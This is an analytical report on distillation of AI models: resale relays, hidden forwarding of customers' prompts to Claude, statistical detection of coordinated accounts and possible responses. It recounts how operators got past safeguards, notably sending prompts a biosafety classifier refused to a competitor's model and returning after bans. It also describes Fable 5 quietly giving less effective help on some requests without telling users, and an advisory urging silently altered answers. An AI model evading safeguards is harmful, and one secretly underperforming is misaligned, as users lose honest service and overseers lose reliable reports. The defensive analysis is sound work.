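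The researchers found 513 open-source projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that turned free access to AI products into separate APIs. Together the projects contained 1,588 routes to 64 services, and 304 of those routes could select or rotate accounts. The study covers only free access, not paid subscriptions or stolen developer keys, and a public project may have few users. Still, it shows that contract terms alone aren't enough to prevent this. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, and 48 restricted account sharing.

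Paid subscriptions have the same weakness. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said StepFun spread its sessions across pools of employee accounts. The agencies recommend comparing usage with the number of subscriptions and looking for new accounts that immediately reach their limits. But a heavy user isn't necessarily sharing a login, since one programmer can leave several coding agents running overnight. Team plans with a named user for each seat would make legitimate sharing easier to distinguish.

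### Agreements to keep no request data

Some business customers use a service with zero data retention, meaning the company running it doesn't store their prompts or responses after answering. A hospital or law firm may want this because stored text could expose patients or clients in a breach. The arrangement also removes much of the evidence a provider would use to investigate an account.

The provider can still keep billing records, and it can run a classifier while the model is answering because the text is available then. But it can't reread last week's prompts after discovering a new form of abuse, and it can't compare the wording of requests from a hundred accounts unless it has kept something derived from the text.

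Anthropic describes a platform that used such a service to hide prompts. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The application presented the work as civilian research but placed it at a military institute.

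Investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and then through a service that kept no data. Its developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside that service. That use is probably how Anthropic learned so much about the platform, including that its developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse.

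Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Banning his accounts did not cut off his customers, because they reached Claude through partners that kept no data, using accounts that belonged to someone else.

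Anthropic's argument for trusted-user programmes in biology depends on keeping some data. The chikungunya case partly supports it, since the classifier worked without stored history but didn't stop the operator from returning. The argument is stronger for research that could lead to either a medicine or a poison. In two other cases, researchers worked on toxins and venoms largely unimpeded by the classifier, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices away from known weapons.

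This doesn't justify storing every hospital's prompts. A provider could delete the text and keep the classifier's scores, which would still reveal an account with hundreds of borderline requests. But an investigator who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the account belonged to a weapons programme or a vaccine laboratory. Alternatively, the customer could store the text for a fixed period and release it only when the provider has specific grounds to ask. That works for a hospital with a reputation to protect, but not for a platform that is itself running the evasion.

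A provider could therefore reserve no-retention agreements for organisations that use the model themselves or can identify the people they serve. If a relay that can't do either had such an agreement, the provider would have no record of the prompt or the user's name.

### Customers whose requests went to Claude without their knowledge

End users in the earlier cases knew which service they were trying to use, but according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. Someone who chose Moonshot's Kimi model could receive an answer from Claude under Kimi's name.

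Most of the nearly 300,000 requests that Moonshot forwarded in ten days went to Anthropic's Opus models. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and later extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. Customers received answers from a stronger model, and their requests gave Moonshot training data based on real people's problems.

These requests would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The 5,380 accounts averaged about 56 requests each over the ten days, or fewer than six a day. The requests also came from real customers with different problems, so they wouldn't have had the repetitive wording of a script written to collect training data. A rate limit or a classifier that checks one request at a time would have caught few of them.

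DeepSeek was more selective. It checked requests for signs that the customer was using another company's coding tool, tagged those customers, and forwarded requests from some of them to Claude Opus. One of the tools was Anthropic's Claude Code, which can connect to other companies' models, so a programmer who set it up to use DeepSeek's model could still end up using Claude. DeepSeek probably chose these customers because coding sessions make especially good training data.

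The only published count of forwarded customer requests is 300,000. Some press reports instead use Anthropic's totals for all distillation by Moonshot and DeepSeek, and so greatly overstate the known scale of the forwarding.

Xiaomi's customers did receive answers from its own MiMo models, and Xiaomi replayed their sessions to Claude only afterwards. It had Claude reconstruct the software environments the customers had been working in, write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model, and judge the quality of answers. Many of the original requests had come through aggregators popular in the United States and Europe, so a customer's data could take this route:

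**Developer → aggregator → Xiaomi → proxy reseller → Anthropic**

The developer had chosen the first two companies and knew that Xiaomi made the model, but had no reason to expect the last two. The reseller could read the data as it passed through, and so could Anthropic.

Xiaomi's replayed sessions included names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic found no sign that they included Americans' data. It believes the three companies probably broke privacy laws and their own terms.

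Some of the forwarded material was sensitive to governments. A Moonshot user who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with China's military uploaded surveillance data about one person, collected by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, to find out whether that person was behaving abnormally. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords.

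DeepSeek forwarded a Chinese technology company's internal documents on the specifications, organisation and strategy of the company's main AI programme. It also forwarded requests from engineers building a police system that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another customer was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry.

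The exposure seems to have alarmed the Chinese government. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Officials visited their offices and interviewed executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. The officials were concerned that the companies had leaked military, police and corporate information to the United States. The investigation suggests that Beijing did not dismiss Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm that the account is true.

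An aggregator could look for forwarding by fingerprinting the models it offers. If a model sold as Kimi kept answering like Claude, the aggregator could investigate or stop offering it. The test would have to use realistic coding sessions, since DeepSeek forwarded only some customers' requests. Fingerprinting wouldn't have caught Xiaomi, because its customers got the model they had asked for.

Moonshot was saving the exchanges itself, so a no-retention agreement between Moonshot and Anthropic would not have protected Moonshot's customers. They would have needed a promise from Moonshot about which companies could receive their data, and a way to check that Moonshot kept the promise. People who handle secrets are safer running a model on their own computers, where its developer can't forward their prompts.

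### What to require of intermediaries

The least disruptive remedy is for aggregators to pass some identity information to the provider. An aggregator could attach to each request a code that stays the same for each end user but doesn't reveal their name, along with the user's country and whether the aggregator has verified them. The provider could then limit or ban one user without cutting off the whole aggregator, and the aggregator could keep the passport and card details to itself.

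The codes are only as reliable as the accounts behind them. A laboratory that opened a thousand accounts at an aggregator would look to the provider like a thousand users. A dishonest aggregator could also invent a new code for every request. Codes would help most with established intermediaries that want to keep their access, and least with proxy resellers.

Requiring intermediaries to verify their users would make fake users more expensive to create. Cloud companies are well placed to do this because they already bill their customers and can see their activity. Smaller aggregators would have to collect sensitive documents and might store them badly. They would also lose sales when customers gave up on verification, so their checks would probably be weak if a provider only asked them to be careful.

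A provider could tie an intermediary's access to how well it prevents abuse. An intermediary that verified heavy users and acted quickly on abuse reports could have high limits and the strongest models, but would lose them if it kept letting banned users back in. The provider would need to test this, for example by checking whether users it had banned came back through the same intermediary. Identity checks make less sense for a company with a simple chatbot, such as a restaurant that uses one to answer questions about its menu. Limiting what the chatbot can do is enough there.

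Refusing a channel altogether gives the provider the most control but loses the most legitimate business, because some companies use only the cloud platform they already have a contract with, and some developers depend on an aggregator to compare models. It also would not stop operators whose software automatically switches to another route.

Providers could keep ordinary models available through aggregators that pass on user codes, and require verification for heavy use of stronger ones. They should refuse to serve their strongest models through a channel that can't distinguish its users and keeps no request data. A provider's classifier could still flag a request on such a channel, but the provider would have no user to ban and no record to investigate. This restriction would require some legitimate customers to move to a direct account or a verified cloud account.

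## Detecting accounts that work together

A provider that verifies every customer can still end up serving one operator through thousands of accounts. Each account may do very little on its own, so the provider has to look for connections between accounts to find the operator.

### Why limits on single accounts fail

Dividing the published totals gives a rough daily average per account for five episodes.

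| Episode | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's peak, July 2026 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 users | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba's peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout and did an equal share of the work. OpenAI counted about four requests per user over the two days, but only included those that matched one extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent many other requests.

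Zhipu's average is the least certain. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through Zhipu's system for cleaning extracted reasoning, and the table's average is based on the assumption that all of them went through the 273 accounts in the same ten days. Anthropic also attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in that period. If the same accounts carried all of those, the average would be about 1,100 a day per account.

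Honest customers easily reach these levels. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) simulated campaigns whose accounts were as active as typical regular users in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Each account sent about 33 queries a week, or roughly five a day, so Moonshot's relay accounts were only slightly more active than those users.

Programmers' accounts can be much busier, because a coding agent usually sends a new request each time it has read a file or run a command. If an agent sent one request every 20 seconds, it would send 900 in five hours, more than the average Alibaba account sent on the campaign's busiest day.

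A cap of 500 exchanges a day would therefore have affected only the last row of the table, and Alibaba could have kept up its peak volume with 6,000 accounts. A cap of 100 would have made that harder by requiring 30,000 accounts, but it would also have stopped the programmer after 33 minutes.

### From shared signals to a cluster

The provider starts by looking for signals in records it already holds. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing, which suggested that one operator was spreading work among them. Anthropic also compared network addresses and looked for prompts with the same structure. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for throughput on the scale of a large company and signs of shared subscriptions.

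A provider can also compare a subscriber's usage with the price of the plan. If a $200 subscription supplies $3,000 worth of tokens every month at the per-token price, several people may be sharing it.

Next, the provider links accounts that share signals. Rare signals should count for more than common ones. Five accounts on one payment card very probably belong together, but thousands of accounts on one university's network address may have no other connection. If a provider treated every shared address as a firm link, it could group thousands of unrelated users of a popular VPN into one cluster.

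The provider then scores the cluster as a whole. The score should reflect what the accounts do together, since being linked isn't suspicious in itself. For example, a company that pays for forty employees' accounts with one card also creates a cluster. Anthropic looks for huge volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and subjects that are especially useful for training a model.

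Finally, people review the result. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who work out what an actor was doing and how before the company bans the accounts involved. Investigators can't do this for every ban. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, so software almost certainly made most of those decisions without a person.

Operators weaken these signals by mixing a campaign's traffic with other people's, as the 20,000-account proxy network in Anthropic's February report did. The table lists an innocent explanation for each signal and shows how mixing affects the signal.

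| Signal | Innocent explanation | Effect of mixing in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment method | A company pays for its staff | The card still links the reseller's accounts, but not to a particular customer |
| Shared network address | An office, a university or a VPN | Students and laboratories appear at the same address |
| Coordinated timing | A deadline or a scheduled job | Customers' own working hours blur the campaign's schedule |
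| Repeated prompt structure | A product adds the same instructions to every request | Repeated prompts become a smaller share of each account's traffic |
| High usage for the subscription price | A programmer runs agents overnight | Light users bring down the average for a group of accounts |

Payment and network records can reveal a reseller even when the provider can't tell which of the reseller's customers is distilling. These records may be enough for a provider that wants to stop resale, but they don't show which laboratory, if any, collected the model's answers.

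Anthropic said Moonshot's use of several types of account made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. A provider may have a card number for a direct API account but only a cloud company's name for an account bought through that company, so it cannot compare their payment records.

### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. It uses a test that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

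- Fraudulent accounts flagged: 25,000 × 0.90 = 22,500
- Honest accounts flagged: 9,975,000 × 0.005 = 49,875
- Total flagged: 72,375, of which 31% are fraudulent

The test clears 99.5% of honest customers, yet more than two-thirds of the accounts it flags are honest, because honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones 399 to 1. At ten minutes per account, reviewing every flagged account would take about 12,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly seven people.

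The provider can shorten the list by keeping only accounts that a second test also flags. This helps less if the same honest customers set off both tests. In the table below, the second test catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts that the first one flagged.

| Share of wrongly flagged honest accounts that the second test also flags | Honest accounts left | Fraudulent accounts left | Fraudulent share of the list |
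|---|---|---|---|
| No second test | 49,875 | 22,500 | 31% |
| 0.5%, if the tests are fully independent | 249 | 20,250 | 99% |
| 10% | 4,988 | 20,250 | 80% |
| 50% | 24,938 | 20,250 | 45% |

Signals that accounts are working together are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose 300 students work on the same assignment in a university library the night before it is due. They share a network address, send requests at the same time and ask nearly the same questions. The deadline explains all three signals. A shared payment card would add more evidence that the accounts are working together, because the assignment gives students no reason to use the same card.

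Adding the second test also raises the number of fraudulent accounts the provider misses from 2,500 to 4,750. The provider could use the first signal alone to decide which accounts to watch more closely, and require both signals before doing anything a customer would notice.

Anthropic uses the same logic in its classifiers. The company's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more. The first stage can raise more false alarms because it doesn't refuse requests itself. Anthropic also uses two stages to block distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

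Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for that system. If that rate applied to accounts, the provider in the example would wrongly flag up to 9,975 honest ones. If it still caught 90% of fraudulent accounts, about 69% of the accounts it flagged without a second signal would be fraudulent.

Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times makes clear whether the rate applies to accounts or requests. If it applies to requests, then at the upper limit a programmer who sends 900 a day could have nearly one wrongly blocked every day, while for someone who sends five a day this would happen less than once every six months. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) says customers may also have to pay for legitimate requests that Anthropic blocks.

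### Finding a campaign from what it asks

Earlier detectors such as PRADA (2019) examined each account's queries separately. When an operator divides the work among many accounts, no single account provides enough evidence for these detectors to flag it. Recent research has analyzed traffic from many accounts together.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that checks queries in batches of 1,500. It turns each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how much the batch as a whole differs from past ordinary traffic. It sets the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary batches with one another, so the provider doesn't need examples of attacks.

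They tested their detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones, drawn from four published extraction methods. They also adapted six older detectors to the same task. The table shows their detector and three of the older ones.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary batches | Caught when the whole batch is an attack | Caught when 10% is | Caught when 5% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 100% | 93.7% | 59.0% |
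| Mahalanobis, which scores how unusual each query is | 14.2% | 100% | 83.2% | 70.5% |
| SEAT, from 2021 | 13.6% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| PRADA, from 2019 | 7.3% | 77.8% | 25.4% | 18.9% |

The last columns show how mixing campaign queries with ordinary ones affects detection. When campaign queries made up 5% of a batch, the new detector missed about four in ten such batches. The Mahalanobis detector caught more of them but raised an alarm on one in seven ordinary batches. An alarm also doesn't identify the accounts responsible, and in a batch with 5% campaign queries, 1,425 of the 1,500 queries are legitimate.

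The method did worse on traffic that changed from week to week. Khilar used about a million real chat messages from 98,331 scrambled network addresses, which stood in for accounts. Liu and colleagues' test was set to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks but raised them in 11.6%. At that setting, it caught 60% of simulated campaigns that asked computer-generated maths questions. Shifts in what people ask are often innocent, because real users start new projects and follow the news.

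Khilar instead looked for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. The software summarises the topics each account asks about, compares them with the previous month's traffic, and finds the group with the strongest shared shift. It then compares that group with the most distinctive groups from past weeks, so a campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than any group of ordinary users.

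Khilar fixed the method before the final test, then ran it on 17 later weeks. Simulated campaigns of 50 accounts asking questions from a maths dataset triggered the three main detectors in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Detectors that examined single accounts had caught almost none in earlier weeks. When half of each account's queries were ordinary ones, two of the three detectors found nothing, but the third still caught the campaign in 50 to 96% of weeks.

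A false-alarm rate of 2% of weeks means about one false alarm a year, and even one could put dozens of honest accounts under suspicion. Providers can't compare the 2% directly with the 0.5% in the example above, which is a percentage of accounts.

The main weakness is in detecting campaigns among large numbers of accounts. Khilar's 50 accounts made up between 14 and 50% of those under observation. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector combined a reliable false-alarm rate with a useful chance of catching the campaign. In the example of 10 million accounts, 0.25% are fraudulent, a tenth of that 2.5% level.

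A provider can reduce this problem by first narrowing the search. If payment and network records pointed to 100,000 accounts, 20,000 of them fraudulent, the fraudulent share would rise to 20%. Content could then help separate the campaign from the reseller's other customers. If the records pointed mostly to university networks, the search would be narrower but not much more useful.

A provider also has to be careful about what activity it treats as normal. In a simulation, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the detection threshold. Khilar recommends keeping fixed copies of older data alongside the continually updated comparison data, so that staff can notice if the threshold has drifted.

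It may be impossible to detect relays such as Moonshot's from queries alone, because the forwarded questions could be statistically the same as those honest customers ask. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so this limit remains theoretical. A relay might still be detectable if it forwards only valuable requests or switches between unrelated people's projects within one account.

### Finding the rest from timing

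Content-based detection usually identifies only part of a campaign. In the earlier weeks of Khilar's data, 94 to 100% of the accounts one detector flagged belonged to the simulated campaign, but the detector found only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts. The flagged accounts were a good starting point for finding the rest. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96 to 100% of the total by comparing topics, but had told the software how large the campaign was and chosen thresholds using knowledge of the test data.

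Khilar (2026) found in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* that timing can also expand the list. Suppose an operator runs eight copies of a program and shares 40 accounts among them. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, then sends another, often through a different account. At most eight requests are in progress at once, however many accounts the operator adds, and when one account goes quiet, another soon becomes busy.

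Forty unrelated customers don't take turns like this, so their total activity rises and falls much more. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

N is the number of requests in progress across all the accounts, Xᵢ is the number on account i, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated accounts. If the operator's eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and choose among the 40 accounts at random, the ratio is about 0.2.

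Khilar started with a fifth of a group's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted with those. With 20 minutes of data, a randomly chosen group member had a 92 to 100% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen outsider for several common ways of dividing up requests. Khilar tested this on 742 accounts on a live system set up for the purpose and on between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts in records from a commercial service.

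Those percentages overstate the accuracy of the ranked lists. In one trial with 703 accounts, only 72% of the top-ranked accounts belonged to the group when it chose accounts at random. The figure fell to 29% when the group always chose the least busy account, and the ranking was no better than chance for a group of agents. A frontier provider would have to rank millions of accounts outside the group, so many more of them would appear near the top by chance.

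Detection was harder still without known accounts to start from. When Khilar hid artificial groups in the commercial records and searched for them this way, the search failed. The software did find two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, with almost identical request counts, and classified them as relays. Shared software could explain the pattern, but the records don't show who ran the accounts or why.

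A provider can also experiment by randomly delaying the end of some answers by a fraction of a second and checking whether requests on other accounts then start later too. Because the provider chose the delays, it can calculate how often chance alone would produce the same result. In Khilar's test, a delay of 150 milliseconds on half the answers made users wait an extra 76 milliseconds on average. Operators could easily defeat the experiment, however, so it is more useful for confirming a suspicion about a careless operator than for clearing anyone.

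A stronger version slows a suspected group at random times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulation, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup system 82 to 98% of the time. It took twelve weeks, during which any honest members of the group would have had slower service.

Both studies are by one independent researcher, Khilar, and neither used a frontier provider's logs. Khilar recorded predictions before each experiment and reported the ones that failed, 74 of 184 in the first study and 16 of 68 in the second. This makes the results easier to trust as an honest record, but another team still needs to reproduce them on API traffic.

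### Honest users who look like a campaign

People who evaluate models are the clearest example. They send standard test questions in bulk, often from several accounts, and record every answer. In Khilar's final test, groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in 87 to 88% of weeks, compared with 86% for simulated distillation.

Academic research can look like coordinated fraud. A team comparing how a model answers small variations of a question may send thousands of nearly identical prompts. A psychologist might repeat one prompt five hundred times to see how much the answers vary. If members of a research group share a grant, their accounts may also share a payment card and a university address.

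Automated agents send many prompts, including repeated ones. Two programmers who have never met can send the same long instructions because the coding tool they both use adds them. An agent may also reach the account's usage limit on the day its owner opens the account, which is one of the signs the US agencies recommend watching for.

Companies also divide work among accounts for ordinary reasons, such as keeping departments' bills separate. Khilar included a legitimate company with ten API keys in the timing tests, and the software linked its keys as accurately as those of any simulated campaign. An aggregator's customers can look coordinated too.

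Providers could let evaluators and researchers register their accounts, expected volume and project dates in advance. A reviewer would then know why a cluster of accounts had appeared. Providers should still monitor registered accounts, since a distiller could claim to be running an evaluation. But a confirmed institution and a volume that matches the stated plan would count in the user's favour.

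Some cases will stay uncertain even then, because an evaluator and a distiller can send the same questions and receive the same answers. They differ in what they do with those answers, which the provider normally can't see.

### Error rates that providers don't publish

No provider appears to have published the share of real campaigns or fraudulent accounts that it misses. OpenAI comes closest with an internal test of whether automated attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning. The attackers' average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra's updated ones. This measures how well one safeguard resists attack, so it excludes operators who collect only final answers.

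Anthropic's claim that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data has a similar limit, because Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises. Khilar also quotes Anthropic as saying that it bans distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after they start a campaign, but that figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught.

A provider could estimate how many fraudulent accounts it misses by comparing the results of two detection methods. Suppose payment records identify 1,000 fraudulent accounts and the timing of activity identifies 800, with 400 on both lists. Timing has then identified 40% of the accounts on the payment list. If it identifies the same share of all fraudulent accounts, there are about 2,000 in total. The two methods together have found 1,400, so about 600 remain undetected. The number undetected would be higher if both methods tend to catch the same careless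 operators.

Staff could check that estimate by running their own test campaigns and examining a random sample of accounts that no test had flagged. With only 25 fraudulent accounts per 10,000, the sample would need to be large or concentrated on groups where fraud is more common.

Providers don't publish how many accounts they wrongly ban for distillation either. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, but that figure covers every kind of violation and includes only people who appealed. A provider would get a better estimate by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, appealed or not, without telling them which signals led to each ban.

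## Responding once a campaign is found

A provider that has linked a group of accounts to one operator can ban them or keep watching them. A ban ends their access but alerts the operator, who may open new ones. If the provider waits, investigators can gather more evidence, but the operator keeps collecting the model's answers. Either way, the provider may have linked some customers' accounts to the campaign by mistake.

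### Seven possible responses

Providers publish few timings, so the speeds in this table are rough.

| Response | Speed | What the operator learns | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban one account | Minutes | That something about this account gave it away | The customer loses all access until an appeal succeeds |
| Ban the whole cluster at once | Days or weeks of preparation, then minutes | That the provider connected the accounts | Everyone wrongly linked loses access on the same day |
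| Demand verification | Hours to days | That the provider is suspicious | Delay, loss of privacy, and a ban for customers who can't pass |
| Slow the traffic | Minutes | Little at first, since congestion looks the same | Slower work |
| Watch to learn more | Starts at once but stops nothing | Nothing | Staff may read a customer's prompts |
| Withhold the most valuable outputs | Immediate once built | That the outputs have changed | Less information about how the model reached its answer, and sometimes broken software |
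| Alter responses | Immediate once built | Nothing until the operator tests the answers | Worse answers with no explanation |

An operator can easily absorb bans that come a few at a time. If an operator has 5,000 accounts and pays $3 to replace each one, banning 100 a day costs the operator $300 a day and barely interrupts the campaign. The operator can also compare the accounts that survive with those that don't, and work out how the provider detected them. Banning all 5,000 together costs the operator $15,000, stops the campaign until replacements are ready, and gives fewer clues about the detection method.

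Anthropic tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to a particular organisation before banning them, so that it can act against everything the organisation uses at once. The drawback is that the campaign continues during the investigation.

At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, five days of watching would have let through about as many exchanges as MiniMax's February total. Watching is most useful while investigators are still finding new accounts every day. Once they stop finding them, delay mostly benefits the operator. If the operator is attacking other people, as the criminals using stolen keys were, a provider should not wait at all, because the delay could harm more people.

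Demanding verification suits cases where the provider is unsure whether an account is fraudulent, because an honest customer can clear their name. However, an operator who has recruited stand-ins may also pass. The provider can also limit the damage during an investigation by slowing the traffic. If it halves what each account can send, the operator needs twice as many accounts to keep up the volume, while an honest customer can still work.

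### Where the operators went next

Alibaba moved quickly to a second pool of accounts, which shows that a large ban can achieve little if it leaves another route open. Anthropic doesn't say whether it already knew about the second pool, or how far traffic fell during the switch. A two-week interruption may have delayed a model, but if the interruption lasted only an hour, Alibaba lost little more than the accounts.

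A provider can measure how a ban affects an operator's collection by counting the exchanges it attributes to that operator in the weeks before and after the ban, across every pool of accounts it later discovers. The number of banned accounts doesn't measure how much the operator still collects.

MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours because Anthropic had released a better model, not because of a ban. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies took the speed as evidence that MiniMax was monitoring providers and had its infrastructure ready. A provider therefore needs its protections in place on the day it launches a model. It could also make suspicious accounts wait a few weeks for the new model. This would do relatively little harm to a wrongly suspected customer, who could still use the older one.

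The MiniMax case also shows that a provider can learn how a campaign works by watching it. Anthropic found this one early enough to follow the process from data collection to launch. It did not say how long it watched or when it cut MiniMax off, so readers can't judge how much data MiniMax collected in the meantime.

Zhipu's switch away from Fable is the best evidence of deterrence, but it concerns only one skill on one model. Zhipu had built security exercises from public vulnerability data and wanted a leading model to solve them. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable after its cyber safeguards degraded the attacks. Zhipu judged the safeguards on two other models to be weaker, so it had another American provider's top model solve the exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

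Alibaba could get around a ban with new accounts, but these would not have helped Zhipu, because Fable's safeguards applied to the requests themselves. Such safeguards are harder to escape than a ban, as long as the other models a campaign could switch to are also protected. Anthropic can strengthen the safeguards on its older models, but not on competitors' models.

None of these cases shows a laboratory giving up distillation. Zhipu may still have gained less after its move, if the models it switched to were worse at security work than Fable. The Information reported that restrictions on Claude similarly pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, but this is unconfirmed. If a provider cut distillation of its own models by 90 million exchanges and the operators collected 60 million more from other providers, total distillation would fall by only 30 million exchanges.

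### Protecting the reasoning trace

A provider can also leave an account open but withhold the output most useful for training. Reasoning traces are useful because they include the steps that a student model would otherwise have to infer from the answers. Jiang (2026), summarising a test called DistillGuard, reports that most of the nine defensive configurations did little to impair the student. The student's lowest maths score, 31.4%, came from removing the teacher model's written reasoning.

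Anthropic shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning trace. Both Anthropic and OpenAI give the customer's software an encrypted copy of the trace to send back with the next request. Operators got around protections of this kind in 2026, and the providers then fixed them.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer check, in which the API confirms that each encrypted piece of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. A developer can instead choose to have the affected reasoning removed, so that Claude answers without it.

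Ordinary software can also fail the check. Many applications shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space, and Anthropic thinks this is the most common reason developers will have to change their code. According to Anthropic, an application can also fail if it adds a temporary reminder to an earlier message, or if an image it links to changes between requests. Removing the reasoning avoids the error but can greatly increase how much text Claude has to produce, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. Anthropic has added its own features for shortening conversations and for changing tools partway through.

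Anthropic introduced the check for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Older accounts are exempt on several models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This exemption gave established customers time to adapt. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Bans are also more effective on some newer models, including Fable 5.2, because only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it. The operator of a banned account can't simply continue from the saved reasoning on a new account. Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same organisation, so colleagues can still share work. A customer who switches to an unlinked account doesn't get an error, but the response is slower and uses more tokens.

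These measures protect only the hidden trace. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes operators who ask a model to grade another model's answer and explain its grading in full. The explanation is part of the visible answer, so encrypting the trace doesn't protect it. The provider has to recognise the request as part of a campaign or accept that the operator will get something useful.

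Withholding the trace also hurts people who never send suspicious requests. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that traces help users understand how a model produced an answer and can give them more reason to trust it. A developer investigating why an agent made a mistake has less information when the provider supplies only a summary.

### The proposal to alter responses

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider could limit the depth of the reasoning, reach the correct answer by different paths, or make the style inconsistent. It could also move suspects to a less capable model without telling them. The agencies also say providers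 should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

The argument for keeping the change secret is that an operator who knew about it would switch to another route, just as a ban would only lead them to look for new accounts. An operator who doesn't know could keep paying for data that trains a poor model, and might not find out until after the training run.

The agencies themselves report that the accused companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, which weakens this argument. Those checks may find a change big enough to spoil a training run, while a smaller one may do little damage. Most honest customers have no such checks, so a wrongly suspected customer may be less likely than a distiller to notice the change.

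The number of people affected depends heavily on how certain the provider has to be before acting. CyberInsider says the advice applies to high-confidence cases, but the advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts. In the earlier example with 10 million accounts, altering responses for every account flagged by the first test would give nearly 50,000 honest customers worse service. Requiring a second test could still leave thousands of them affected.

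SecureWorld notes that the advice is now public, so any heavy user might reasonably wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Even a provider that never altered an answer could lose some trust.

Some alterations do much less harm than others. Changing the style of a correct answer can leave it correct. Switching to a weaker model makes a wrong answer more likely, and a customer who pays for the stronger model then has the same complaint as someone whose reseller substituted a cheaper one. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to the outputs. Stronger noise gives more protection but makes the model less accurate and useful.

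Altered answers can also reach people who had no part in the campaign. If Anthropic had put errors into its answers to the requests Moonshot forwarded, a programmer who thought they were using Kimi could have installed faulty code. A provider should therefore alter answers only in ways that keep them correct, even when it has confirmed a campaign.

### Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5

Anthropic tried silent intervention for a related purpose when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, where Anthropic described the model's safeguards. Fable would give less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, and users would not be told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

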